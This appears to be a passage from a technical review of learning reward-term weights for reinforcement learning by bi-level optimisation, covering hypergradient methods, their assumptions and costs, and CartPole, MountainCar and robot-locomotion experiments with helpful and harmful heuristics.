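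Evidence from another field also suggests that weights need not be exact. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trains simulated human arms to operate computer interfaces. When the reward left out physical effort, the weight on distance to the target could vary over three orders of magnitude with hardly any effect. In a tracking task, any weight between 0.125 and 1 on the success bonus gave good performance. But too large a weight on effort made the arm fail, and the safe limit depended on the effort model. A designer who is unsure how much to weight a penalty should probably start with a small weight.

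Another way to deal with mismatched units is to rescale the heuristics before the search. Hu and colleagues multiply their heuristic reward by a factor chosen for each robot, to bring it to the same scale as the task reward. This makes a starting weight of 1 sensible, but somebody still has to choose the factor, which is itself a weight.

### Sign and range

Xie and colleagues run HalfCheetah, Hopper and a two-legged walker in an easy version, with weights between 0 and 1, and a hard version, with weights between −1 and 1. The easy version assumes that the designer has given each heuristic the correct sign. For example, if the designer already rewards speed and penalises torque, the outer loop only has to set the size of each weight.

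That trust can be misplaced, because signs are easy to get wrong. The paper's table of weights defines the robot dog's penalty for bouncing as minus the squared vertical speed and gives it a weight of −2. Taken literally, the two minus signs cancel and the dog is rewarded for bouncing. This is almost certainly a notation error, but the same error in code would be serious. With weights from 0 to 1, the outer loop could set the term's weight to 0 but could not turn the term back into a penalty.

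The wider range doubles the volume of the search space for each heuristic. A random draw from it gets every sign right one time in four with HalfCheetah's two heuristics, but only one time in 512 with the robot dog's nine. Xie and colleagues gave the hard versions 20 million training steps instead of 5 million, and a search by gradient alone still did much worse on them. For the Isaac Sim tasks, which include the dog, they used only the range from 0 to 1.

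They recommend stronger priors for problems with very many weights, meaning that designers should narrow the ranges using what they already know. Halving the range of each of nine weights makes the search space 512 times smaller, which helps if the good weights are still inside it. But knowing which half to keep takes the kind of knowledge that comes from manual tuning. If a weight keeps reaching the end of its range, that is a sign that the designer cut off the wrong half.

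The initial weights also act as a prior. Hu and colleagues start every weight at 1, and Gupta and colleagues first train for a while on the plain sum of the rewards. Both methods therefore rely on the heuristics as written until the task score gives a reason to change the weights. Xie and colleagues start from random weights instead.

### Constant or state-dependent weights

A constant weight is one number, which a designer can read, question and reuse. A state-dependent weight is a function, usually a neural network, and is much harder to inspect. Hu and colleagues found that learning was faster with a constant weight when a heuristic was good everywhere or bad everywhere, but that state-dependent weights did better when the heuristic was good in some states and bad in others.

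As with the centre bonus, the weights can depend only on what the state contains. By default, Gymnasium leaves HalfCheetah's forward position out of the state, so the designer would have to add it before speed could have a lower weight past the 5-metre mark.

Scale also matters when the weights depend on the state. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number is harmless only if the number is the same in every state. If a robot's rewards are positive and count ten times as much while it crouches, the best policy may be to stay crouched.

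A constant heuristic, such as Hopper's bonus of 1 for staying upright, raises a further difficulty because multiplying it by a weight that varies with the state gives a reward that can take almost any shape within the permitted range. The outer loop can then reward any posture, whether or not the designer intended it, and the list of heuristics no longer limits what the combined reward can encourage. No theorem rules out harm from this, so the outer score is the only check. Bahrpeyma lists the method of Hu and colleagues as having no proof, unlike potential-based shaping, that the combined reward preserves the best policy.

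### The judgement that remains

The outer loop adds its own settings. Xie and colleagues update HalfCheetah's weights every 5 rounds of training and consider jumping to new ones every 25. For the robot arm that lifts a cube, they update the weights every 50 rounds and consider a jump every 500. Gupta and colleagues must choose how strongly to favour rewards that a short-sighted learner can use. Researchers must also choose the ordinary settings, which they often don't report. Of the ten papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt.

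For HalfCheetah, bi-level weighting saves the designer very little work. Manual tuning requires finding one ratio, while bi-level weighting requires choosing two thresholds, a range and a schedule. The method saves more work as heuristics are added. With nine terms, the designer would have to tune eight ratios by hand, but bi-level weighting may still need only a few thresholds.

| Decision | Manual tuning | Bi-level weighting |
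|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Often unwritten; the designer watches the agent and decides | The designer writes it down before training, with thresholds |
| Which terms to include | The designer revises the list between runs | The designer supplies the list; the outer loop can reduce a term's weight to zero, and a free term can add to the list |
| Units of each term | The designer absorbs them into the weights | The designer rescales the terms, or accepts that some ratios will be hard to find |
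| Sign of each weight | The designer sets it | The designer sets it with a range from 0 to 1, or leaves it to the search with a range from −1 to 1 |
| Size of each weight | The designer sets it | The outer loop finds it, within the designer's range |
| Whether weights vary with the state | Usually constant | The designer chooses, and decides what the state contains |
| Training settings | The designer sets those of the learner | The designer sets those of the learner and of the outer loop |
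| When to stop | When the behaviour looks good enough | When the task score is high enough or the computing budget runs out, both of which the designer sets |

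## Computing how a change of weights changes the learned policy

Once the designer has chosen the criterion, the heuristics and the range of weights, the outer loop must determine which way to move each weight. It could change each weight slightly in turn, train a new policy each time and compare the scores, but with nine heuristics every update would need nine extra training runs. Training is also random, so the scores of two runs with identical weights may differ by more than the effect of the small change. Gradient-based methods avoid the extra runs by calculating this effect from the existing run. The result is the outer gradient, which much of the literature calls the hypergradient.

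### A robot with one adjustable number

Take a robot whose whole policy is one number $\theta$, its running speed in metres per second. The inner loop trains it on a speed reward $\theta$ with weight $w_1$ and a torque penalty $\theta^2/2$ with weight $w_2$:

$$G(\theta,w)=w_1\theta-\tfrac{1}{2}w_2\theta^2$$

The designer wants a speed of 2 metres a second and scores the robot by $J(\theta)=-(\theta-2)^2$. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave this score out of the inner loop. Training raises $\theta$ until the slope of the combined return, $w_1-w_2\theta$, reaches zero at $\theta^*=w_1/w_2$. With both weights at 1, the robot runs at 1 metre a second and scores $-1$.

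The weights affect the score only through the policy, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dw}=\frac{dJ}{d\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}$$

The factor $dJ/d\theta$ is the ordinary policy gradient, computed from the task reward alone. Here it is $-2(\theta-2)=2$. The factor $d\theta^*/dw$ describes how the learned policy changes with the weights. Differentiating $w_1/w_2$ gives $(1/w_2,\,-w_1/w_2^2)=(1,-1)$, so the outer gradient is $(2,-2)$, and following it increases the weight on speed and decreases the weight on torque.

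A step of 0.1 along that gradient moves the weights to (1.2, 0.8). The retrained robot runs at 1.5 and its loss falls from 1 to 0.25. A step of 0.25 moves them to (1.5, 0.5), the robot runs at 3, and the loss is 1 again. The gradient was correct in both cases, but it only describes small changes.

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so the outer gradient must have no component in that direction. Here the dot product of the weights and the gradient is $1\times2+1\times(-2)=0$, as required. The same check works on a real implementation, provided the weights are constant and the inner loop has no bonus for randomness.

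A real policy has thousands of parameters, and there is no formula for $\theta^*$. The methods all compute $dJ/d\theta$ in much the same way but differ in how they estimate $d\theta^*/dw$.

### Estimates from the inner updates

Hu and colleagues offer three estimates, which they say trade accuracy against computation. The simplest gives the policy network the reward weights as an input alongside the state. The network then computes its actions partly from these weights, so standard software can differentiate the actions with respect to them.

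The drawback is that the network has to learn the right slope as well as the right action. Suppose the one-number robot computes its speed as $a+bw_1+cw_2$ and trains only at weights (1, 1). Any $a$, $b$ and $c$ that add up to 1 give the correct speed, so $b$, the estimated effect of the speed weight, could take any value. The estimate becomes meaningful only if the weights vary during training, and even then it reflects what the network has learned so far.

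The next estimate differentiates a single inner update. With learning rate $\alpha$, one update of the robot is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha(w_1-w_2\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta'}{dw}=\alpha\,(1,-\theta)$$

This treats the old $\theta$ as a constant. At $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$ it gives (0.1, −0.1), which has the right direction but is a tenth of the right size. At $\theta=0$, where the robot has not started moving, it gives (0.1, 0). The torque weight seems to have no effect, because a robot at rest incurs no torque penalty and one update is too short for that to change. With a real policy, the calculation adds up the heuristic rewards that followed each action and attributes them to the weights through the change they made to that action's probability.

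But the old $\theta$ was itself the product of earlier weights. The most accurate of the three estimates by Hu and colleagues therefore keeps a running record $D$ of how the current policy depends on the weights, starts it at zero, and revises it at every update:

$$D'=(I+\alpha H)\,D+\alpha A$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the inner gradient changes with the policy, and $A$ describes how it changes with the weights. For the robot, $H=-w_2$ and $A=(1,-\theta)$. If $\theta$ stays at 1, the record reaches 65 per cent of the true value (1, −1) after ten updates and 99.5 per cent after fifty. The record also needs a column for every outer parameter, which is manageable for nine constant weights. But if a policy and a weight network have 10,000 parameters each, the record has 100 million entries.

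A program can get the same information by storing every inner update and differentiating backwards through the sequence. Gupta and colleagues tried this "unrolled" version but don't recommend it. It does not require the inner loop to have converged, but its memory use grows with the number of updates.

### Differentiating the end of training

The main method of Gupta and colleagues ignores the path and uses a fact about its end. Write $\Delta(\theta,w)$ for the inner gradient, the direction in which the learner wants to move the policy. When training has converged, that gradient is zero:

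$$\Delta(\theta^*(w),w)=0$$

If the weights change slightly and the learner converges again, the gradient is zero again. So the direct effect of the weights on $\Delta$ and the indirect effect through the policy must cancel:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial w}}_{A}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}}_{H}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}=0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}=-H^{-1}A$$

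For the robot at weights (1, 1), $H=-1$ and $A=(1,-1)$, so $-H^{-1}A=(1,-1)$, as before. $H$ is called the Hessian when $\Delta$ is a true gradient. It measures the curvature of the inner return. We divide by it because the same change of weights moves the best policy further when the return is flatter around its peak.

With real data, both matrices are averages over recorded attempts. Write $\psi_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more likely:

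$$A=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\psi_t\Big(\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{j-t}\,\frac{\partial R_w(s_j,a_j)}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\frac{\partial\psi_t}{\partial\theta}\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{j-t}R_w(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

For constant weights, $\partial R_w/\partial w$ is the list of separate rewards, so $A$ pairs each action with the rewards that came after it, such as the speed reward and torque penalty. This $H$ ignores the fact that a changed policy visits different states. Gupta and colleagues can ignore this because their inner loop trains only on stored attempts.

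A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian $H$ with a trillion entries, which is impractical to store, let alone invert. Two standard techniques avoid both steps. The chain rule needs only the product of the row vector $v=dJ/d\theta$ and the inverse, not the inverse itself. Software can also compute the product of a vector with $H$ by differentiating the scalar $\Delta\cdot v$, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

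The remaining task is to build an inverse out of such products, and the Neumann series does that. For a single number $c$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac{1}{c}=1+(1-c)+(1-c)^2+(1-c)^3+\dots$$

With a curvature of 0.5, five terms add up to 1.94, close to the true inverse of 2. With a curvature of 2.5, the true inverse is 0.4, but the running total goes 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44 and diverges. To prevent this, we can multiply the curvature by a small factor $\eta$ before summing, then multiply the sum by $\eta$. With $\eta=0.2$, five terms give 0.39.

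The sign also matters. The learner maximises the inner return, so at a strict maximum every curvature in $H$ is negative, and the series applies to $-H$:

$$-H^{-1}\approx\eta\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(I+\eta H)^i$$

The running record also adds up to exactly this after $K$ updates near convergence, if $\eta$ is the learning rate. A single term gives the one-update estimate. So these methods differ mainly in how many updates they account for, and the implicit method does this while storing only a few vectors.

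Gupta and colleagues cut the series off after the fifth power and set $\eta$ to 0.0005 or 0.001. With $\eta$ at 0.0005, the six terms add up to about 0.003 in a direction with a curvature of 1, where the true inverse is 1. At a curvature of 500, the sum reaches 82 per cent of the true inverse. Such large curvatures are possible because their $H$ adds up rewards over whole attempts. Where the curvature is small, though, the method with these settings does little more than differentiate one update. Their optimisers rescale each step, which corrects the overall size but not the balance between flat and sharp directions.

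The pseudo-code also has two sign errors that largely offset each other. It drops the minus sign in front of $H^{-1}$ and applies the series to $H$ instead of $-H$. At a curvature of 10 and $\eta=0.0005$, the printed procedure and the correct one differ by about 2.5 per cent. With many more terms, the printed procedure would diverge.

Xie and colleagues take the same implicit approach, but their printed formula can't be right. It uses the second derivative with respect to the weight parameters, whereas Gupta and colleagues use the one with respect to the policy parameters. When the weights are constant, the combined return is linear in them, so the second derivative is zero and has no inverse. The printed formula also omits the mixed derivative $A$, and its series lacks the scaling and the change of sign. They start from the correct condition, that the inner gradient in $\theta$ is zero,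 so this is probably a slip in the write-up. Anyone reproducing the method would need to derive the formula again.

The table compares the costs, for a policy with $d$ parameters and an outer loop with $m$.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as an input to the policy | Very little | One more differentiation | The slope is arbitrary unless the weights vary |
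| One update | About $d+m$ numbers | About one more gradient | Misses delayed effects |
| Running record | $d\times m$ numbers | $m$ products with $H$ at every update | Too large for a weight network |
| Unrolled | Grows with the number of updates | A backward pass through all of them | Too large for long training |
| Implicit | About $d+m$ numbers | One product with $H$ for each further term | Needs a converged inner loop |

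There is little evidence that the implicit method scales. The largest policy that Gupta and colleagues trained had one hidden layer of 32 units. For HalfCheetah, that is fewer than 800 parameters, few enough that a laptop could have inverted the Hessian exactly.

### Rewards for a short-sighted learner

The outer loop of Gupta and colleagues also learns the inner loop's discount factor $\gamma$, by the same implicit calculation. Its objective is

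$$J(\theta^*)-\lambda_\gamma\,\gamma$$

so it earns a small premium for every reduction in $\gamma$ that does not hurt the task score. This is the term that stops it from ignoring the heuristics. A goal worth 100 points and ten steps away is worth 90 to a learner with $\gamma=0.99$ but only 0.1 to one with $\gamma=0.5$. The second learner can hardly see the goal, and will only reach it if the combined reward already points the right way at each step. A constant −1 per step would not be enough.

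In the extreme case $\gamma=0$, a suitable reward would be the long-run value of each action. The learner could then choose well by looking at only the next reward.

A lower discount factor can also make a heuristic safer, but only up to a point. For the bonus in the middle of the grid, the largest safe value peaks at about $\gamma=0.71$ and falls if $\gamma$ is lowered further.

The designer must also choose the coefficient $\lambda_\gamma$, whose effect depends on the scale of the task score. Gupta and colleagues set it to 4 in the grid world, where reaching the goal adds 100 to the score. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.5 then adds about 2 points to the outer objective, too little to offset missing the goal. They used 0.25 in MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill for a reward of 1. The same reduction in $\gamma$ there adds about 0.12, enough to offset up to 12 more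 failures in every 100 attempts. For HalfCheetah they kept $\gamma$ fixed.

### When the gradient is zero

If we replace the robot's smooth score with a pass mark, the robot succeeds only if $\theta$ exceeds 1.9. At $\theta=1$ a slightly faster robot still fails, so $dJ/d\theta=0$. The learned policy responds to the weights exactly as before, but the outer gradient multiplies that response by zero. No other estimator can help, because zero is the correct gradient.

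Random actions make the slope nonzero again. Suppose the robot's speed on each attempt is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. This lowers every policy's combined return by the same amount, so $\theta^*$ stays at 1, but some attempts now pass by chance, and more of them pass as $\theta$ increases.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Success rate at $\theta=1$ | Slope $dJ/d\theta$ | Chance of any success in 100 attempts |
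|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | About $10^{-19}$ | About $10^{-17}$ | Practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 0.015 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.16 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.27 | Practically 100% |

In theory, any noise gives a slope, but the outer loop estimates that slope from a limited number of attempts, and the estimate is exactly zero if none of them succeeds. With 100 attempts per update, the estimate is zero seven times out of eight at a noise of 0.3, but rarely zero at 0.5. Later on, the noise makes it harder to pass reliably. At $\sigma=0.5$, the robot must aim for a speed of 2.54 to pass 90 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues name weak gradients from sparse criteria as one reason the outer loop gets stuck, and they restart it from new weights when this happens.

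The response $d\theta^*/dw$ can also be zero. In the earlier example of a robot that can only stand still, walk or sprint, with task and speed weights of 1, walking is the best policy for any torque weight between 0.56 and 2.5. A small change of weight within that range doesn't affect the policy, but at 0.56 the robot suddenly switches to sprinting. Gupta and colleagues describe the same pattern of flat stretches and sudden jumps, and smooth it in the inner loop by either subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of the policy parameters or adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. With either term, the best policy becomes a compromise that shifts gradually as the weights change.

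### Gradients without second derivatives

The entropy bonus also makes a much simpler formula available. If the policy can assign any probability to any action, the best one under the bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$. Here $Q$ is the return to expect after the action, bonus included, and $\tau$ is the size of the bonus. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, differentiate this expression directly and so never meet the Hessian. For a weighted sum of rewards with constant weights, their result becomes

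$$\frac{\partial\log\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(F_i(s,a)-\bar F_i(s)\Big)$$

where $F_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total of reward $i$ to expect after action $a$, and $\bar F_i(s)$ is its average over the actions the policy might take. Raising the weight on speed makes an action more likely if that action leads to more speed than usual.

For a single decision, the outer gradient for weight $i$ is then the covariance between the task score and reward $i$, divided by $\tau$. With all weights and $\tau$ at 1, the robot with three behaviours walks 93.6 per cent of the time, stands still 4.7 per cent and sprints 1.7 per cent. Its average torque penalty is −3.06, and walking, the only successful behaviour, has a penalty of −3. Success therefore goes with slightly less torque than average, so the outer gradient for the torque weight is positive, at 0.057. The gradients for the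 task and speed weights are 0.060 and 0.078. All three are positive because larger weights reduce the relative influence of the entropy bonus and make the robot walk more reliably.

The penalty method also avoids the Hessian. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* trains two policies side by side. One maximises the combined return $G$. The other maximises $J+G/\lambda$ for a small $\lambda$, so the task score $J$ shifts it slightly away from the first. Each reward's component of the outer gradient is approximately the difference between the two policies' totals for that reward, divided by $\lambda$.

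For the one-number robot at weights (1, 1) with $\lambda=0.1$, the ordinary policy runs at speed 1 and the nudged policy at 1.167. This gives an estimated outer gradient of (1.67, −1.81), compared with the true gradient of (2, −2). A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the bias but increases the noise. With $\lambda=0.01$, the estimate improves to (1.96, −1.98), but the speeds differ by only 0.02, and any error in measuring them is multiplied by 100.

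### What the theorems assume

All the formulas based on $H$ require a converged inner loop, an invertible $H$ and an inner optimum that doesn't jump when the weights change. In practice, the inner loop converges only roughly. Gupta and colleagues run 15 inner updates between changes of the weights, starting from the previous policy. With 15 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the one-number robot would reach a speed of 1.36 instead of 1.5 after its weights moved to (1.2, 0.8). The formula would then give an outer gradient of (1.61, −2.18) instead of (1.25, −1.88), so the outer step would have nearly the right direction but be too long.

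A nearly flat inner return causes a worse problem, because it can make the outer gradient very large. At weights (0.1, 0.1) the robot still runs at speed 1, but the outer gradient is (20, −20). A step size of 0.1 would make the torque weight negative, and the inner problem would then have no best speed. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports such exploding gradients in experiments where the outer loop changes the environment and the inner agent's reward is unknown. A method with full knowledge of that reward got trapped in local optima. The paper's method, which estimates the reward and discards poorly determined directions, avoided them.

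The third requirement fails where policies with different task scores tie for best in the inner loop, because the outer score has no derivative there. An entropy bonus removes such ties by making the best policy unique. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* proves that, as the bonus shrinks to zero, the policy converges to the most random of the tied policies.

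Most recent theory concerns how many samples an algorithm needs to bring the squared length of the outer gradient below some small $\epsilon$. The table shows how this number grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Work | Main assumptions | Samples needed | Effect of halving $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Finite states and actions; fixed entropy bonus | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11 times as many |
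| *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm*, fixed bonus | Finite states and actions; invertible $H$; no false optima in the penalised problem | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| The same, fading bonus | As above | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Saxena and colleagues | No false optima in the inner loop; a stable inner optimum | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

The $\epsilon^{-10}$ rate looks very poor, but it is the only one in the table for the original problem, which has no entropy bonus. The other three results are for a problem that keeps the bonus. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) gets the best rate and also covers continuous states and actions, which robots need. It estimates quantities like $F_i$ with learned value functions, in effect one for each reward. If the policy network cannot represent the ideal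 policy, the paper's bound includes an error that more data does not reduce.

Later methods build on three algorithms from 2024. According to Yang and colleagues, PARL uses second derivatives and needs an invertible Hessian, PBRL uses penalties, and HPGD uses sampled first derivatives. Kusaka and colleagues object that HPGD and the method of Yang and colleagues are hard to use in practice because both need to revisit chosen states or start from them at will. This is possible in a simulator but not with a robot on a factory floor. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses assume an inner loop without constraints. Those analyses don't cover a designer who enforces a torque limit during training instead of penalising torque.

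Some of the assumptions are hard to satisfy. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm* assumes that $H$ is invertible for policies that turn a table of scores into probabilities. Adding 5 to every score in one state leaves those probabilities unchanged, so $H$ is zero in that direction and has no inverse. This redundancy does little harm in practice, since neither gradient points in that direction. Fixing one score per state would remove this particular redundancy.

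The assumption of no false optima, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, matters more. Under this condition, the inner gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly the best possible. Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is known to satisfy only a weaker version. The fastest rates depend on the full condition, but if it held, an inner loop trained on the task reward alone would not get stuck either, and the designer would have little need for heuristics.

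Even then, the theorems guarantee only that the outer gradient becomes small. For the robot that must exceed 1.9 and acts without noise, the outer gradient is zero from the start, even though the success rate is also zero.

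## What happens when some of the heuristics are harmful

The outer gradient should lower the weight of any heuristic that hurts the task score. But it describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether a full training run undoes the harm. In the most direct tests, Hu et al. and Gupta et al. deliberately gave their methods bad heuristics and compared the results with training on the plain sum of the rewards.

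### A reward for dropping the pole

CartPole is a standard small task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In the version used by Hu and colleagues, the task reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and an attempt lasts at most 200 steps. Their helpful heuristic adds 0.1 for each push towards the side the pole leans to, which rights it. Their harmful heuristic subtracts 0.1 for each push that reduces the lean. They trained PPO 20 times in each condition, starting every weight at 1.

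When the learner could choose the force freely and had the helpful heuristic, the average weight rose to about 1.5 with the outer gradient estimated from one inner update, and to 1.8 with it estimated from a running record of past updates. With the harmful heuristic, the weights turned negative. Training on the plain sum stayed at a low score, while training with either of these two estimates reached about 180 steps. A third variant, which feeds the weights into the policy, reached only 130.

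The table gives the average number of steps per attempt. The first row shows PPO trained on the task reward alone, and the other rows show the best variant of the outer loop.

| Heuristic | Two fixed pushes | Freely chosen force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | About 180 |
| Helpful | Almost 200 | Slightly better than with none |
| Harmful | Above 170 | About 180 |
| Random | 150 | About 170 |

When the learner could choose how hard to push, the outer loop undid the damage from the harmful heuristic but gained nothing from it, since the learner would also have reached about 180 without it. When the learner could only choose between two fixed pushes, it did slightly better than it would have without the heuristic.

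### Why the weight passes zero

A harmful heuristic can end up helping because a negative weight reverses it. Suppose the pole leans to the right and the learner has not yet discovered which push leads to a fall many steps later. Only the heuristic then distinguishes the two pushes, and it takes 0.1 from the correct one. With an entropy bonus of 0.1 and a heuristic weight of $w$, the best policy makes the correct push with probability

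$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}$$

At the starting weight of 1, this is 27 per cent. At a weight of 0 it is 50 per cent, so the learner is no longer misled but still chooses at random. At −1 it is 73 per cent, and at −3 it is 95 per cent. The task score keeps improving as the weight falls below zero, so the outer gradient keeps lowering the weight.

The weight can become strongly negative. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Hu and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked about a graph in which the weight fell to about −100. At that weight, each correct push earns 10 points while a fall loses 1, so the policy trains almost entirely on the reversed heuristic.

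Reversal works well here because the cart can move in only two directions, so if a heuristic reliably favours the wrong direction, its opposite favours the right one. Another reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper thought it slightly misleading to call such a reward harmful, because its signal is useful once inverted. Many bad heuristics have no useful opposite. For example, reversing a reward for how fast a robot swings its legs would only reward the robot for keeping them still.

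Gupta and colleagues also used a useful heuristic with its signs reversed. They tuned a conventional controller to balance the pole, then gave the learner 5 points for each action that matched the controller's and took away 1 for each that did not. The misaligned version took away 5 points for a match and gave 1 otherwise. CartPole normally gives 1 point a step, so when the two rewards are simply added, the learner loses 4 points whenever it acts like the controller and gains 2 whenever it doesn't, and dropping the pole at once scores higher than following the controller for 500 steps.

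The experiments also tested two heuristics in MountainCar, the hill-climbing task. One rewards pushing in the direction the car is already moving, which is a known solution, and the other rewards speed. The scores below are average steps out of 500 for CartPole and average task reward out of 1 for MountainCar.

| Task | Heuristic | Outer loop | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Match the controller | 487.2 | 498.9 |
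| CartPole | Do the opposite | 475.5 | 9.04 |
| MountainCar | Push in the direction of travel | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar | Go fast | 0.90 | 0.63 |

When the CartPole heuristic was good, the outer loop scored about 2 per cent lower than the plain sum. Noisy updates may have disturbed weights that were already right. The difference may also be due to chance, because the reported uncertainty on the score of 487.2 is 9.4.

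The speed reward in MountainCar is the harmful heuristic that a designer might most easily write in good faith. The car needs speed to climb, but reaching the top ends the attempt and stops the speed reward, which is probably why some policies kept rocking in the valley. The outer loop helped here too, but much less than in CartPole, and about one attempt in ten still failed.

### Heuristics that are right in some states

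A single constant weight can correct a heuristic that is wrong in every state. A reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues suspected that a constant weight would have been enough in all their experiments, and asked them to try it. In the version of CartPole where the agent can choose the force freely, the agent learned better and faster with a constant weight than with any of their three methods, whether the heuristic was helpful or harmful, so the network that computed a weight for each state was unnecessary in that task.

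The same reviewer proposed a test that would need such a network, and Hu and colleagues ran it. The heuristic gave a reward of 0.1 for righting a pole that leaned to the right and a penalty of 0.1 for righting one that leaned to the left. Any constant weight except zero then teaches the learner to balance on one side and fall on the other. State-dependent weights did best, and the constant weight lost its advantage. The learned weights varied considerably with the angle of the pole. They also varied with the position of the cart, although the fault in the heuristic depended only on the angle, so the network had probably learned some noise as well.

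In a grid world, Gupta and colleagues tested a heuristic that was wrong only near the start, where it gave the agent more reward the further it was from the goal and so encouraged it to stay put. Near the goal, the heuristic penalised distance, which encouraged the agent to finish. The outer loop learned weights that cancelled the misleading reward near the start, and the agent could still use the heuristic near the goal.

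The outer loop also acted locally in the grid with a bonus in the middle. The learned weights were negative at the centre, so the agent lost reward by entering it. A weight of zero would have removed the incentive to circle, but the inner loop had first trained on the plain sum, and a penalty drives a circling agent away faster than removing the bonus would. The penalty then gave the agent a reason to go round the centre, although the centre lay on the way to the goal.

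Maps like these are useful evidence because the combined reward of Gupta and colleagues includes a free term. A good score alone would not show whether the outer loop had corrected the heuristic or used the free term to add a reward that outweighed it.

Random rewards are the hardest case of this kind. Hu and colleagues drew them from the range −1 to 1. In any given state, such a heuristic favours one push over the other, and the favoured push is right only by chance. The weights would have to change sign between similar states to use the heuristic, or all be near zero to ignore it. The outer loop managed neither completely, since its best result with two fixed pushes was 150 steps, against 170 without a heuristic.

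Bahrpeyma repeats the claim that the method can exploit useful heuristics, ignore harmful ones and turn some unhelpful ones into useful ones. The CartPole results are stronger evidence that the method can reverse a heuristic than that it can ignore one.

### When the heuristic is a torque limit

Hu and colleagues also tried five simulated robots, using the simulator's own reward as the task reward. Their heuristic was

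$$f(s,a)=k\Big(0.25-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}|a_i|\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of joints, $a_i$ is the torque on joint $i$ and $k$ is a scaling factor chosen for each robot. It rewards the robot for keeping its average torque below 0.25, which conflicts with moving fast. For HalfCheetah, $k$ was 100, so a robot that applied no torque earned 25 points a step from the heuristic. The task reward pays that much only for running at 25 metres a second.

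They kept the weight between −1 and 1 and ran each method ten times. The outer loop reduced the heuristic's influence in every task. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, a snake-like robot, torque fell more slowly during training than with the other methods. In Hopper and Walker2d, torque rose. The gain in score was clearest in Hopper, where two of their estimates did far better than the comparison methods. Torque in those runs first fell and then rose again, so the outer loop may have favoured lower torque until this hurt the task score. The three named comparison methods also used the torque heuristic, so the test doesn't show how much of its harm remained.

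A reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper raised a more basic objection. The torque heuristic came from earlier work on training robots under constraints, where the limit was a safety measure. The reviewer asked what had happened to that purpose, since correcting a safety term to raise the task score "just gets us back to square one". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cared only about the task reward in this test. By that standard the limit was harmful, but a designer who needed it would call the outer loop's correction a failure. It would have been safer to include the limit in the task criterion.

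The HalfCheetah test by Gupta and colleagues avoids this problem because the torque penalty is not part of their task reward. With the simulator's default penalty, agents trained with the plain sum and with the outer loop both learned to run. With four times that penalty, only agents trained with the outer loop made progress, over 15 trials. The correction was simple, since a weight of 0.25 on the enlarged penalty restores the default exactly. The outer loop learned only that weight and a constant reward, which has no effect on HalfCheetah's best policy. The test therefore shows that gradients can find one weight on a robot with six joints, but not that they can find several at once.

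### What the protection depends on

In CartPole, Hu and colleagues set the learning rate for the weights fifty times higher with the harmful and random heuristics (0.0005) than with the helpful one (0.00001). They say they wanted the weights to move quickly away from 1 in the harder tests. But a designer who doesn't know whether a heuristic is harmful can't know which rate to choose. A fairer test would have used the same rate throughout.

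Gupta and colleagues list one group of settings for each task, which is fairer, but they chose those settings through a wide search. In the grid world, the learning rates of both loops strongly affected the result. Across the four tasks, their experiments used 15 to 16 years of single-threaded processor time, for problems that are mostly small enough to solve in minutes. Some of that computation is normal for research, but a designer who had to repeat the search would save little effort by not tuning the weights.

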